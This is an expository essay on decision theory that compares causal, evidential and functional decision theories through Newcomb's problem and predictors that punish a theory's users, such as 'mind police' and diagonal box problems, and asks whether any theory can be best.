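# Predictors that punish a decision theory, and whether they show that no decision theory is best

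## Decision theories, predictors and what "best" could mean

A decision theory is a rule for choosing an act, given an agent's beliefs and preferences. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years over which rule is right, relying heavily on imaginary cases with a predictor. The predictor is a person, demon or machine that sets an agent's payoffs based on a prediction about the agent or the agent's decision theory. For any decision theory, we can describe a predictor that makes that theory's users do badly. Some people conclude that no decision theory is best. Whether they are right depends on what the predictor responds to and what they mean by "best".

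### Three theories and one formula

The main theories in dispute all start from expected utility. Utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has the example of a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Passing is worth 1 to her after studying and 5 after an idle week; failing is worth −8 after studying and −2 after an idle week. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. In general, for an act *a* with possible outcomes *o*:

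EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

The theories share this formula and disagree about the word "if".

**Evidential decision theory** (EDT) reads it as ordinary conditional probability. The agent supposes that she has chosen the act, updates all her beliefs on that supposition, and picks the act with the highest expected value:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

An act can score well here because it would be good news about something it does nothing to bring about. Defenders of **causal decision theory** (CDT) regard that as a mistake. Their rule is to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value:

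EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

The *do* operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal models. It sets the act to *a* as if from outside, recalculates the probabilities of whatever the act causally affects, and leaves all other probabilities unchanged. An older version of causal decision theory, by the philosopher David Lewis, gets the same effect without the operator. The agent lists the hypotheses *K* about how the things she cares about depend causally on her acts, and computes Σ P(K) × U(K and a), where P(K) does not change with the act.

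**Functional decision theory** (FDT) is much younger. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, ask the agent to think of her decision as the output of a mathematical function, one that other things in the world may also compute. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe give the same answer to the same sum, though neither affects the other. In the same way an agent's twin, or a predictor with an accurate model of her, will arrive at the answer that she arrives at. She should therefore choose the output of her decision procedure that would have the best results wherever that procedure is run or predicted:

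EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(my decision procedure outputs a)) × U(o)

This formula needs a model of what would be different if a function had an output that it logically cannot have. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for building such a model. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) say more bluntly, in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how users of FDT could find out what they need to know. The theory's standing among philosophers is correspondingly low. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a journal referee of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper explained why FDT has had trouble gaining traction among philosophers, and separately argued that it is wrong.

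FDT and two close relatives are together called logical decision theories. Timeless decision theory (TDT) is Yudkowsky's earlier proposal. His post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarizes it as the advice to choose as though one controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai's 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where the agent is source code that receives its memories and sensory data as one string and must choose another string as its output. The agent is "updateless" because it picks the best overall policy without first updating on what it has just observed. MacDermott and colleagues find UDT and FDT hard to compare because neither has a full formal definition, but they think both are meant to capture the same notion of dependence.

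In most of life, the choice among these theories makes no difference. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that all three formulas give the same number whenever an act correlates only with things it causes. That condition fails when there is a predictor, because the prediction correlates with the act but isn't caused by it.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known predictor case in 1960, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces an opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already predicted her choice. If it predicted that she would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside. If it predicted that she would take both, it left the opaque box empty. She knows all this and cares only about money.

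| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let *p* be the probability that the forecast is correct, the same for people who take one box and people who take two. A follower of EDT computes:

- One box: 1,000,000 × p
- Both boxes: 1,000 × p + 1,001,000 × (1 − p) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 × p

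One box comes out ahead when 2,000,000 × p is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when p is above 0.5005. The predictor has to beat a fair coin by only a twentieth of a percentage point. At 99% accuracy the two figures are $990,000 and $11,000. (The calculation assumes that the agent is not already certain what she will do. If she gave taking one box a probability of zero, she would have nothing to condition on.)

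A follower of CDT reasons that the money is either already in the box or not. Let *q* be her probability that it is. Nothing she does can change q, so taking one box is worth 1,000,000 × q and taking both is worth 1,000,000 × q + 1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, and the comparison doesn't involve p, so she takes both however good the predictor is. A follower of FDT reaches the same figures as EDT by different reasoning. The forecast depends on what her decision procedure outputs, so when she imagines a different output she also imagines a different forecast, and she takes one box above the same threshold.

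With a perfect predictor (p = 1), users of EDT and FDT walk away with $1,000,000 and users of CDT with $1,000.

People who favour one box think that this settles the matter, but two-boxers have a good reply. Suppose, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* does, that a friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would leave you better off. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. You therefore know her advice before she gives it, and it seems odd to go against the advice of someone who has all the facts and wishes you well. One-boxers do end up richer, but people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, and upgrading doesn't make anyone rich. On this view, one-boxers were given better options and then chose badly among them. The textbook reports no consensus in sight.

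Users of EDT and FDT both take one box in Newcomb's problem, so the usual case for separating the two theories is a smoker who believes that smoking is harmless and that a gene causes both cancer and the urge to smoke. In the textbook's version, smoking adds 1 to her utility and cancer subtracts 10, and she puts the chance of cancer at 80% if she finds that she smokes and 20% if she does not. Under EDT, smoking scores −7 and abstaining −2, so she abstains even though she believes smoking is harmless. Users of CDT smoke. So do users of FDT, because a gene, unlike a predictor, contains no model of how the agent decides. Some modified versions of EDT also permit smoking, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that the same modifications lead agents to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

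### What a predictor can respond to

Newcomb's predictor tries to determine only which boxes the agent will take. Other predictors could look for other facts about her, and arguments about these predictors quickly go wrong unless we distinguish four things.

An **act** is what the agent does, such as paying a shopkeeper for bread. The shopkeeper hands over the bread because the agent pays, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds to a forecast of what the agent will do.

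A **disposition** is what the agent would do in each situation, including situations that never come about. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in the second box only if it forecasts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing both boxes full*. Users of CDT and EDT would take both boxes at that point, since they can see the money, so they almost always find the second box empty. They lose the million because of their disposition to take both full boxes, an act they almost never get to perform. Users of FDT would leave the $1,000, so they almost always find the second box full.

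A **program** is the step-by-step procedure that produces the disposition. A predictor would be responding to the program if it read the agent's source code and paid only agents whose code finished in under a thousand steps. It could pay one agent and not another even if both would make the same choice in every possible situation.

A **theory** is the rule that a program implements, if it implements one. Many programs can implement the same theory, in different languages and at different speeds. Some predictors respond to the theory an agent uses. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind reader who gives an agent $1,000,000 if and only if she predicts that the agent follows EDT. Stephen Casper's "mind police" punish an agent for using a particular theory, regardless of what the agent chooses.

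An agent's program and inputs determine what it will do, but nobody can infer the program or the decision theory from the behaviour. For example, two machines might only ever choose between a sure $40 and a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. No predictor is involved, and the coin is independent of the choice. One machine runs EDT and computes the expected payout conditional on choosing the ticket. The other runs CDT and computes the expected payout under an intervention that sets its choice to the ticket. Both get $50 and take the ticket. Their dispositions are identical over everything they can face, even though their theories differ. Anyone who only watched their choices, or predicted them perfectly, would have to treat the machines alike, but someone who inspected their programs could pay one and fine the other.

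The example works only if the machines never face a Newcomb problem, because they would choose differently in one. A lookup table avoids this restriction. The table lists what an EDT program would do on every input it could receive, and a second program looks up its input and gives the listed answer. The two programs always make the same choice, but the second computes no expected values.

### Four meanings of "best"

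Calling theory T the best decision theory could mean any of four things. Three of them concern how well T's users do. In this report, one theory *outperforms* another in a problem when its users can expect more utility in that problem.

The most ambitious claim is that **no theory outperforms T in any problem** that can be coherently described, including problems with predictors that punish a particular decision theory. Newcomb's problem shows that CDT lacks this property, and the smoking case shows that standard EDT lacks it too.

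A more modest claim is that T is **never outperformed in some class of problems**. The strength of this claim depends on the class. CDT, EDT and FDT always agree in problems where the act causes everything that correlates with it, so being unbeaten in that class gives little reason to prefer any one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that one theory might match or beat every rival in a larger class, the "fair" problems, if someone can make that notion precise. These are roughly the problems in which payoffs depend on what agents do or would do, and not on how they reach their choices.

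Or T might **do best on average** under a stated distribution of problems. T can then lose sometimes, so long as it wins often enough or by enough. Christopher Meacham, quoted in Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), holds something close to this. He thinks that if the users of one theory can generally expect to be richer than the users of another, that is at least some reason to prefer the first theory. Which theory does best on average can depend heavily on the distribution. Suppose that an agent meets only two kinds of problem, Newcomb's with a perfect predictor and a smoking case in which a cigarette is worth $1,000 to her. EDT's users come out $999,000 ahead of CDT's users in Newcomb's problem and, if the gene is equally common in both groups, $1,000 behind them in the smoking case. EDT then does better on average only if more than one problem in a thousand is Newcomb's.

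Finally, T might **give the correct account of rational choice, however much its followers earn**. Many causal decision theorists understand their theory this way. They grant that one-boxers end up richer but deny that this makes one-boxing rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal theorist can agree that a rational person would prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, and still hold that the act of taking one box is irrational.

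Greene traces this disagreement to a choice about what an experiment should vary. If it varies the act and holds fixed whatever the act cannot cause, taking both boxes always leaves the subject $1,000 richer than taking one. Another experiment could assign people different theories before the predictor makes its forecast, and then the people whose theory recommends one box get the million. Greene prefers the second experiment, which tests a theory by what happens to the people who follow it. Someone who thinks that rationality belongs to single acts will reject that test and deny that a theory's earnings show whether it is correct.

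The argument from punishing predictors bears differently on each of these four claims.

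## Predictors that punish agents for the theory they use

The most direct way to make a decision theory's users do badly is to punish them for using it. Stephen Casper described a predictor that does this in a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about logical decision theories takes place. A powerful agent called the mind police is about to meet agent A and will read A's source code. If the mind police judge that A uses decision theory X, they destroy A. Otherwise they do nothing. A's choice when they meet makes no difference. Casper uses FDT as X, but any theory would work.

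Casper's post defends FDT on the ground that decision theory is about which source code to run, and it describes FDT as the result of using CDT to pick the code that one takes into a Newcomb problem. One reader doubted that any code could be the right one to pick in advance, because code that does well with one predictor may do badly with another, and an agent who can't tell which predictor she is likelier to meet has no way to choose. The reader guessed that there must be a no-free-lunch theorem for agents in this position. (No-free-lunch theorems, which come from the study of search and machine learning, show that all procedures of some kind perform equally when averaged uniformly over all problems of some kind.) Casper replied that the mind police already show that there is no free lunch in decision theory, because for every theory we can describe mind police who destroy its users. The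 reader granted this but found it uninteresting, since the trick works against any theory.

Casper's point is weaker than the phrase "no free lunch" suggests, because even if each theory loses somewhere, one might still do much better than the others on average.

### Three simpler cases

Under the same post, Yudkowsky described a predictor that gives Heaven only to agents whose code picks whichever option comes first in alphabetical order, and punishes agents who make the same choice by a different computation. If the options are "accept" and "decline", an agent who accepts because "a" comes before "d" goes to Heaven, but an agent who accepts because accepting has the higher expected value does not.

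The "Discrimination" case comes from a forum post by a writer called drnickbone, *Problematic Problems for TDT*. Omega, the forums' usual name for a predictor that is almost never wrong, presents Newcomb's two boxes. One always holds $1,000. The other is empty if Omega detects that the agent is running TDT, and otherwise holds $1 million. Omega doesn't care which boxes the agent takes, so an agent who knows her own theory should take both, whether that theory is CDT, EDT or TDT. Users of TDT leave with $1,000 and everyone else leaves with $1,001,000. If Omega looks for CDT instead, the ranking reverses:

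| | Omega punishes TDT | Omega punishes CDT |
|---|---|---|
| User of TDT | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| User of CDT | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Everyone in the table makes the same choice, so we can't judge from their earnings how well anyone chose. But the table shows that neither theory outperforms the other in every problem. We can draw up the same table for any two theories that Omega can tell apart, so no such theory is "best" in the strongest sense, which is never doing worse than a rival in any problem.

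*The Dick Kick'em Paradox*, another forum post, describes a mind reader who kicks anyone who believes in one decision theory and leaves believers in a rival theory alone. The post points out that this would "prove" CDT better than TDT or UDT if the mind reader kicked believers in those two and spared believers in CDT. It concludes that if we allow mind readers in thought experiments, no decision theory is strictly better than another. On this view, Newcomb's problem is the same scenario with a small game added that makes the agent's decision seem to matter.

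Several readers objected that Newcomb's predictor rewards people for taking one box, whatever their reason. Someone who hates touching transparent boxes, or who thinks she doesn't deserve a guaranteed payout, gets the million too. The author answered that the predictor fills the boxes before anyone acts, so it must be rewarding beliefs. The mind reader could even apply the same criterion as Newcomb's predictor and kick everyone whose theory would have them take both boxes.

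But if the mind reader really uses Newcomb's criterion, he responds to a disposition, so he should spare the woman who hates transparent boxes even if she has no theory. The original mind reader and Casper's mind police respond to a theory instead.

It also matters whether a predictor punishes people for using a theory or for believing in it. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), an essay on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, describes a government that tortures everyone who thinks FDT is correct. This government would torture someone who uses CDT but thinks FDT is correct, and would spare someone who decides as FDT recommends but has never heard of it.

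### Finding out which theory an agent uses

A predictor can forecast an agent's choice by running a copy of its program and observing the output. A predictor that punishes agents for using a particular theory needs to know more than the output, because a lookup table can give the same answers without using the theory.

The simplest test compares the text of the program with known implementations of X. The agent can beat this test by renaming a few variables, which changes the text but leaves a program that still implements X. One commenter on *The Dick Kick'em Paradox* says that a mind reader who cares about code might as well care whether the programmer used tabs or spaces. The commenter also suggests that working out which theory a program implements could be as hard as the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that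 no program can do this correctly in every case.

The suggestion is close to a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of the function a program computes, such as "always makes the choice that EDT recommends". If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

To see why, suppose the mind police had a perfect test for whether an agent always chooses as EDT recommends. To find out whether a program M ever stops, someone could write an agent that runs M, waits for it to stop, and then does whatever EDT recommends. This agent always makes EDT's choice if M stops and never chooses anything if M runs forever. The test would therefore show whether M stops, but Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every M.

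Rice's theorem is about what a program outputs, whereas the mind police punish agents for how they compute their outputs. The same construction still works against the mind police if the agent computes EDT's expected values after M halts. The agent's code contains EDT, but the agent uses it only if M halts.

Rice's theorem rules out a test that is right about all programs, but the mind police may need to be right about only one. If A's code is short and plainly written, they can read it. They can also set a time limit and destroy any agent that takes more than a million steps to decide. Or they could keep a list with a single program on it, one that they know doesn't use X, and destroy every agent whose code doesn't match it letter for letter. They would then catch every user of X just by comparing two texts. They would also destroy many agents who had never used X, so it would be odd to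 describe them as punishing X. Still, every user of X would do worse than the agent on the list.

The philosopher William MacAskill has a more basic doubt about whether there is anything to detect. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* quotes his example of an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly where the ordinary one doesn't. If the foreign minus sign means what ours does, the second calculator is computing the negative of each answer. If the sign marks positive numbers in that country, the two calculators are running the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks the calculators are just two physical processes, and that which algorithm each one runs depends on how we interpret it.

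He aims this argument at FDT, whose users need to know which other things are running their algorithm, but it applies equally to the mind police. If he is right, there is no fact about which theory a brain or a chip uses until someone chooses an interpretation. The mind police could choose one and punish accordingly, but another police force could choose a different one and reach a different verdict about the same agent.

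If the mind police can't read the agent's code, they have to infer its theory from its past behaviour. Ordinary behaviour won't help them much, since CDT, EDT and FDT recommend the same actions in most situations. A record of the agent's choices in past Newcomb problems would be more informative, but only about how it used to choose. Casper and the reader who doubted him discussed an agent that has used CDT for years and switches to EDT to escape a mind reader who kills users of CDT. A mind reader who inspects the code will let this agent live, but one who relies on its record may kill it for a theory it no longer uses.

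### Escape by rewriting oneself

Casper asks whether A should overwrite its own code before the mind police arrive, if it has the chance. A would be better off, but he finds it unclear whether an FDT user would do this.

Suppose that A loses 100 units of utility if it is destroyed and 1 if it rewrites its code. The mind police will read the code after A has decided, so rewriting causes them to find a theory they tolerate. CDT, EDT and FDT all assign −1 to rewriting and −100 to staying the same, so all three recommend rewriting. If the mind police had instead read the code yesterday and were only waiting to carry out the sentence, A would lose 1 unit by rewriting and gain nothing, so none of the three theories would recommend it.

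Casper therefore proposes to divide decision theories into *static* ones, which never overwrite themselves, and *autoupdatable* ones, which might. When the mind police come for agents that use X, only an autoupdatable agent can escape. If the mind police instead destroy agents that use autoupdatable theories, the static agent is safe. The autoupdatable agent may still escape if it finds out in time and turns itself into a static program that can never be rewritten. The mind police could respond by destroying every agent that has ever rewritten itself, or every agent that would make itself static when threatened.

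One reader of *The Dick Kick'em Paradox* jokingly suggested believing in the "Dick Kick'em rewards you" decision theory. This is an example of a general strategy for escaping punishment, which is to become whatever kind of agent the predictor rewards. The strategy can't always work, because a predictor may punish agents who use it.

A cleverer plan wouldn't help. What a program turns itself into depends on its code and on what it learns later, so any escape plan is already part of the program the agent starts with. A predictor can punish the agent for starting with that program, and nothing the agent does later can change which program it started with. A commenter on Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* says much the same about a predictor that punishes users of FDT. FDT can improve an agent's decisions, but it can't change which theory the agent began with. No other theory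 can either, so the commenter thinks this can hardly count against FDT.

An agent who is willing to rewrite herself also gives others a way to manipulate her. The reader in Casper's thread imagined a predictor that only pretends that it will kill everyone except users of EDT. Frightened agents switch to EDT, and the predictor then uses XOR blackmail to cheat them. It sends the agent a truthful letter saying that either her house has termites or she will pay the predictor $1,000, but not both. Paying has no effect on whether there are termites, but if she pays, she can infer that there are none, and a user of EDT will pay $1,000 for that good news. The agent would have been better off keeping her old theory and ignoring the threat.

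### Does a theory refute itself by recommending another?

If a theory tells you to stop using it, that seems to count heavily against the theory. People have long made this complaint about causal decision theory (CDT), and it doesn't depend on predictors that punish agents for the theory they use.

Suppose a user of CDT will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow. The predictor will scan her tonight, and this morning she can rewrite herself so that she will take one box. Rewriting herself now would causally affect tonight's prediction, so CDT recommends it if the predictor is accurate enough.

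Yudkowsky calls the program that users of CDT would install "Son-of-CDT". It differs from FDT because a user of CDT has no reason to install anything that sacrifices money for the sake of forecasts already made. He illustrates the difference with a surprise offer from Omega. The agent gets $1 million if the state of the universe one minute ago logically implied that she would raise her hand now, and someone else will pay her $1,000 if she keeps it still. Users of LDT raise their hands. Users of CDT keep still because they can't affect what the universe was like a minute ago. A user of CDT would raise her hand only if she had switched to Son-of-CDT more than a minute earlier.

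The argument against CDT then goes:

1. Before some Newcomb problems, CDT advises its users to replace it with another theory.
2. The correct theory of rational choice would never advise its users to replace it.
3. Therefore CDT is not the correct theory of rational choice.

Supporters of FDT often add that it endorses itself. A commenter on Casper's post, for example, argued that if we start from CDT and revise our views until they are consistent, we will end up with FDT.

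Casper answered that no good decision theory always recommends itself. Any sensible theory X will recommend a replacement to a user who is about to enter a place where the mind police destroy users of X. So if the argument refutes CDT, it also refutes FDT and EDT. The few theories that survive the argument are the worst ones. For example, a theory that tells its users to maximize expected utility but never to rewrite themselves, whatever the consequences, would never advise them to replace it, even when keeping it meant that the mind police would destroy them. The commenter accepted the point.

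One could try to save the argument by restricting it. Yudkowsky claims only that LDT endorses itself in problems where payoffs depend on which choices an agent is disposed to make, and not on which algorithm makes them. Newcomb's problem belongs to this class, but the mind police case doesn't. If we require the correct theory to endorse itself only in these problems, CDT fails, and LDT passes if Yudkowsky's claim is true. He gives no proof in the comment, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove it before LDT has a full formal definition.

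A causal decision theorist will also ask why we should test theories on that class. CDT endorses itself in problems where the rest of the world responds to an agent only through what she actually does, and a defender of CDT could say that these are the problems that count. Yudkowsky's class includes these problems and many others, so it is harder for a theory to endorse itself throughout his class. But that doesn't show that a correct theory must do so. Whether the problems in his class are the fair ones is a separate dispute.

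### Useful and rational

There is also a reason to reject the second premise outright, since it can be rational to make oneself irrational. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives an example inspired by Thomas Schelling's work on threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe. Opening it is dangerous too, because the robber may then kill the whole family to get rid of witnesses. The man has a drug that makes people wildly irrational for a short time, and he drinks it. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber gains nothing by carrying them out and does best to run away. Parfit thinks that it was rational to take the drug, but that what the man does under its influence is irrational, even though it is lucky that he does it.

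Parfit considers a case much like the mind police. Suppose that Satan rules the universe, knows which theory of rationality is best, and makes belief in that theory have bad effects by the theory's own standards. People who accepted the theory would then have reason to stop believing it. But Satan has changed only what it is useful to believe, and the theory is as good as it was before. If Parfit is right, a theory can be correct even when following it means giving up belief in it.

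Yudkowsky accepts a version of this distinction, although he is FDT's best-known advocate. In his view, causal, evidential and logical decision theorists disagree about which algorithm would make an agent most rational, which is a different question from which algorithm would be most useful to have. When the predictor rewards choosing alphabetically, the most useful algorithm chooses alphabetically, and LDT's users should agree while still calling that algorithm irrational. He differs from causal decision theorists in how often he thinks the rational algorithm is not the most useful one. They think this happens in Newcomb's problem, and he disagrees.

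Schwarz, the referee who wrote *On Functional Decision Theory*, takes the causal theorist's side. He describes it as standard lore that people are sometimes better off irrational, and gives blackmail as an example. Stormy knows about an indiscretion of Donald's. If he refuses to pay her and she carries out her threat, both of them suffer, so once she has made the threat it is better for him to pay. Stormy can work this out, so she has a reason to threaten him. She would leave him alone if she knew he was irrational enough to refuse. FDT recommends refusing, so that predictors will foresee the refusal and not make the threat. Schwarz thinks this is insane when the threat has already arrived and $1 would end it for good, because not being blackmailed is no longer an option.

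Schwarz also denies that FDT's users clearly do better. Among people who have already received the threat, those who use CDT do much better than those who use FDT. Over a whole life, people known to use FDT may do better because they get fewer threats. Schwarz imagines an engineer who wants to build an agent that will get as much utility as possible over its lifetime. Even this engineer would be wise not to build an agent that uses FDT if someone were out to punish FDT's users by giving them only bad options while giving users of CDT great ones.

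For the actual world, Schwarz would build an agent that uses CDT and cares about others. He points out that an engineer can change what an agent wants instead of how it decides. If Donald were so proud that he would rather ruin himself and Stormy than give in, he would refuse under CDT, and Stormy would have no reason to threaten him. This doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, where the agent would still take both boxes, but Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise in worlds like ours.

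Schwarz describes one case in which users of FDT do badly even though nobody inspects them. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would much rather be alive and miserable than never have existed. He believes that his father faced the same choice and used FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. A user of CDT with the same father has no children and is happier.

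This case resembles Discrimination more than it first seems, because it specifies that the father used FDT. Suppose instead that every father used the same theory as his son. Fathers who used CDT would be less likely to choose to have children, so fewer sons who use CDT would exist to enjoy the happier life. Schwarz's case shows that users of FDT can be worse off because of what FDT recommended to someone else, but it doesn't show that CDT would do better if it replaced FDT in the story.

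*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* distinguishes sharply between what is useful and what is rational. It holds that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not about which dispositions are good to have or how to program an AI. Its main example is MacAskill's "Bomb". You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. If she had predicted that you would take the left box, she would have put nothing in it. Her chance of error is one in a trillion trillion, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

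FDT says to take the left box. If you are disposed to take the right box, you lose $100 every time. If you are disposed to take the left box even when you see a bomb in it, you almost always find it empty and pay nothing, but you have a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death. The second disposition has the higher expected value unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. The author can accept this calculation. But the bomb is in front of you, and you know that taking the left box will kill you and gain you nothing. So taking it would be irrational, even if the disposition to take it was worth having.

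### What it costs to separate the two

If a decision theory can be rational without being useful, the mind police do not threaten any theory of rational choice. They can make CDT, EDT or FDT disastrous to use, but defenders of the punished theory can reply that the mind police have made rational people suffer.

But anyone can say this about any loss. CDT's defenders already say it about the missing million in Newcomb's problem. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* says it of problems that reward unwise choices, and adds a predictor who puts $1 million in a box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. With that predictor, the two-boxers get rich. Someone who believes in choosing alphabetically could give the same reply, losing money every day and insisting that the world rewards irrational people. If how people fare never counts against their theory, we need some other reason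 to think she is wrong.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz also appeals to representation theorems, which show that anyone whose preferences meet certain basic conditions can be described as maximizing expected utility. He doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that James Joyce's theorem for CDT carries over easily to FDT, and asks which of CDT's conditions on preference they reject. Someone who believes in choosing alphabetically would have to reject some very plausible conditions, since her preferences would change whenever the options were renamed. This is a good reason to dismiss her theory, however much she earns. Such arguments are much less decisive between CDT and FDT, because each side can reject conditions that the other finds obvious. Schwarz admits that he can't prove from neutral premises that one should pay the blackmailer, and he doesn't think that Yudkowsky and Soares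 can prove the opposite.

FDT's supporters have the reverse problem. They count the million that CDT users miss in Newcomb's problem as evidence against CDT, but they don't count the million that TDT users miss in Discrimination as evidence against TDT. They need a reason for treating the two cases differently other than that their own side wins the first and loses the second.

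## Predictors that punish whatever a theory recommends

FDT's supporters could answer that Discrimination is a bad test because Omega checks which theory the agent uses, and Newcomb's predictor doesn't, but that answer doesn't cover every case in which their side loses. *Problematic Problems for TDT* sets Discrimination aside as clearly unfair and focuses on two other problems, in which Omega never looks at the agent. Omega works out what TDT recommends in the very problem it is setting, and arranges the money in the boxes so that people who follow the recommendation get less than people who don't. The boxes and their contents are the same for everyone.

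### Newcomb's boxes with a simulated agent

The first problem uses Newcomb's two boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Before the agent came in, Omega simulated a user of TDT facing this same problem. Omega put $1 million in Box B if the simulated agent took only Box B, and left it empty if the simulated agent took both boxes. Omega tells the agent all of this except what the simulated agent did.

A user of TDT knows that the simulated agent ran the same computation she is running, so they choose alike. If they take both boxes, she gets $1,000, and if they take only Box B, she gets $1 million, so she takes only Box B. A user of CDT can work this out too. She concludes that the simulated agent took only Box B and that the million is therefore there, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. A user of EDT does the same, because her own choice is no evidence of what a user of TDT chose.

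The gap is only $1,000 because Box A holds only $1,000. TDT recommends taking one box as long as Box A holds less than $1 million. If Box A held $999,999, TDT's users would still get $1 million, and everyone else would get $1,999,999.

TDT could close the gap by recommending taking both boxes, but its users would each be $999,000 poorer. The simulated agent would take both boxes, Box B would be empty, and everyone would leave with $1,000. So TDT is outperformed here only because it recommends the choice that earns its users the most.

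Some commenters doubted that the problem makes sense. Omega is supposed to be truthful, but if it tells the simulated agent that it has already run a simulation, either it is lying or there was an earlier simulation, and another before that. drnickbone offered two repairs. Omega can begin with "You may be one of my simulations, but if not...", or it can say that the boxes hold what they would hold if it had put the problem to a user of TDT. Omega can also finish the calculation in a finite time, because it needs only the simulated agent's choice and can end the simulation there, without filling any simulated boxes.

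Other commenters looked for a way to get TDT's users the extra $1,000. One imagined two programs, Alice and Bob, that both run TDT and differ only in their names, which are written in a line of code that the computer ignores. Omega shows both programs the code it simulated, which is Alice's. Alice has to take one box. Bob can see that he isn't the simulated program, so he takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

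drnickbone saw two difficulties with this. The first concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays. Users of TDT are meant to cooperate with their copies in this game, and they might stop if a trivial difference in code were enough for them to treat their choices as separate. The commenter had a good answer. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each face a program that matches their own except for the name, so they are in the same position and will choose alike. In Omega's problem, Alice faces a simulation of her exact code and Bob faces a simulation of someone else's, so they can choose differently.

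The second difficulty is harder to answer. Alice still does worse than Bob, and Omega could just as easily have simulated Bob. For every version of TDT, there is a problem of this kind in which Omega simulates that version. Omega could also keep the code secret and reveal only that the simulated agent used TDT. Then neither Alice nor Bob could rule out being the simulation, and both would have to take one box.

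It might seem that Omega is picking on TDT by simulating its users and nobody else's. In another variant, Omega tosses a fair coin and simulates a user of CDT if it lands heads and a user of TDT if it lands tails. As before, it puts $1 million in Box B only if the simulated agent took one box. The average payoff to a theory's users then depends on what both theories recommend:

| | Other theory recommends one box | Other theory recommends both |
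|---|---|---|
| Own theory recommends one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Own theory recommends both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

TDT recommends one box and CDT recommends both, so TDT's users average $500,000 and CDT's users average $501,000. CDT does better even though Omega treats the two theories identically. But TDT can't improve on its advice, since its users would get only $1,000 if it recommended both boxes, whereas CDT's users would get $1 million if CDT recommended one box. One commenter concluded that CDT makes a stupid mistake that happens to hurt its own users less than TDT's. A causal decision theorist would defend taking both boxes here, just as in Newcomb's problem. Either way, the $1,000 lead is poor evidence that CDT gives better advice.

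### Ten boxes

In Problem 1, TDT could at least have drawn level by giving worse advice. In drnickbone's second problem it can't draw level at all.

Omega presents ten numbered boxes. One holds $1 million, the others are empty, and the agent may take only one. Omega has simulated a user of TDT in this problem many times to find which box she is least likely to take, and has put the million there. If several boxes tie, it has used the one with the lowest number.

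A user of TDT wins only if she takes the box she was least likely to take. Ten probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be above 10%, so her chance of winning is at most 10%. She reaches 10% only by taking each box with equal probability. All ten boxes then tie, and the million is in box 1. Users of CDT and EDT can work this out too, so they take box 1 and always get $1 million, while TDT's users get $100,000 on average. With a thousand boxes, TDT's users would win one time in a thousand, and the others would still always win.

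No other recommendation would help, because Omega places the million according to whatever probabilities TDT recommends. Anyone else who can calculate those probabilities can choose the right box. A user of TDT can calculate them too, but if she acted on the result, TDT would be recommending that box and Omega would have put the money in a different one.

A commenter noticed that this isn't specific to TDT. Omega can simulate users of any theory, which the commenter called XDT, and then XDT's users win at most 10% of the time. Someone who uses a different theory and has enough computing power can simulate a user of XDT, find the million and take it. The commenter wondered whether this proved that no decision theory is best.

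Problems like this are called *diagonal* problems, after an argument by the mathematician Georg Cantor. Given any list of infinite sequences of digits, Cantor built a sequence that isn't on the list by making it differ from the first sequence in the first digit, from the second in the second digit, and so on. Similarly, a diagonal decision problem is set up so that whatever a particular theory recommends in it, another option has a better outcome.

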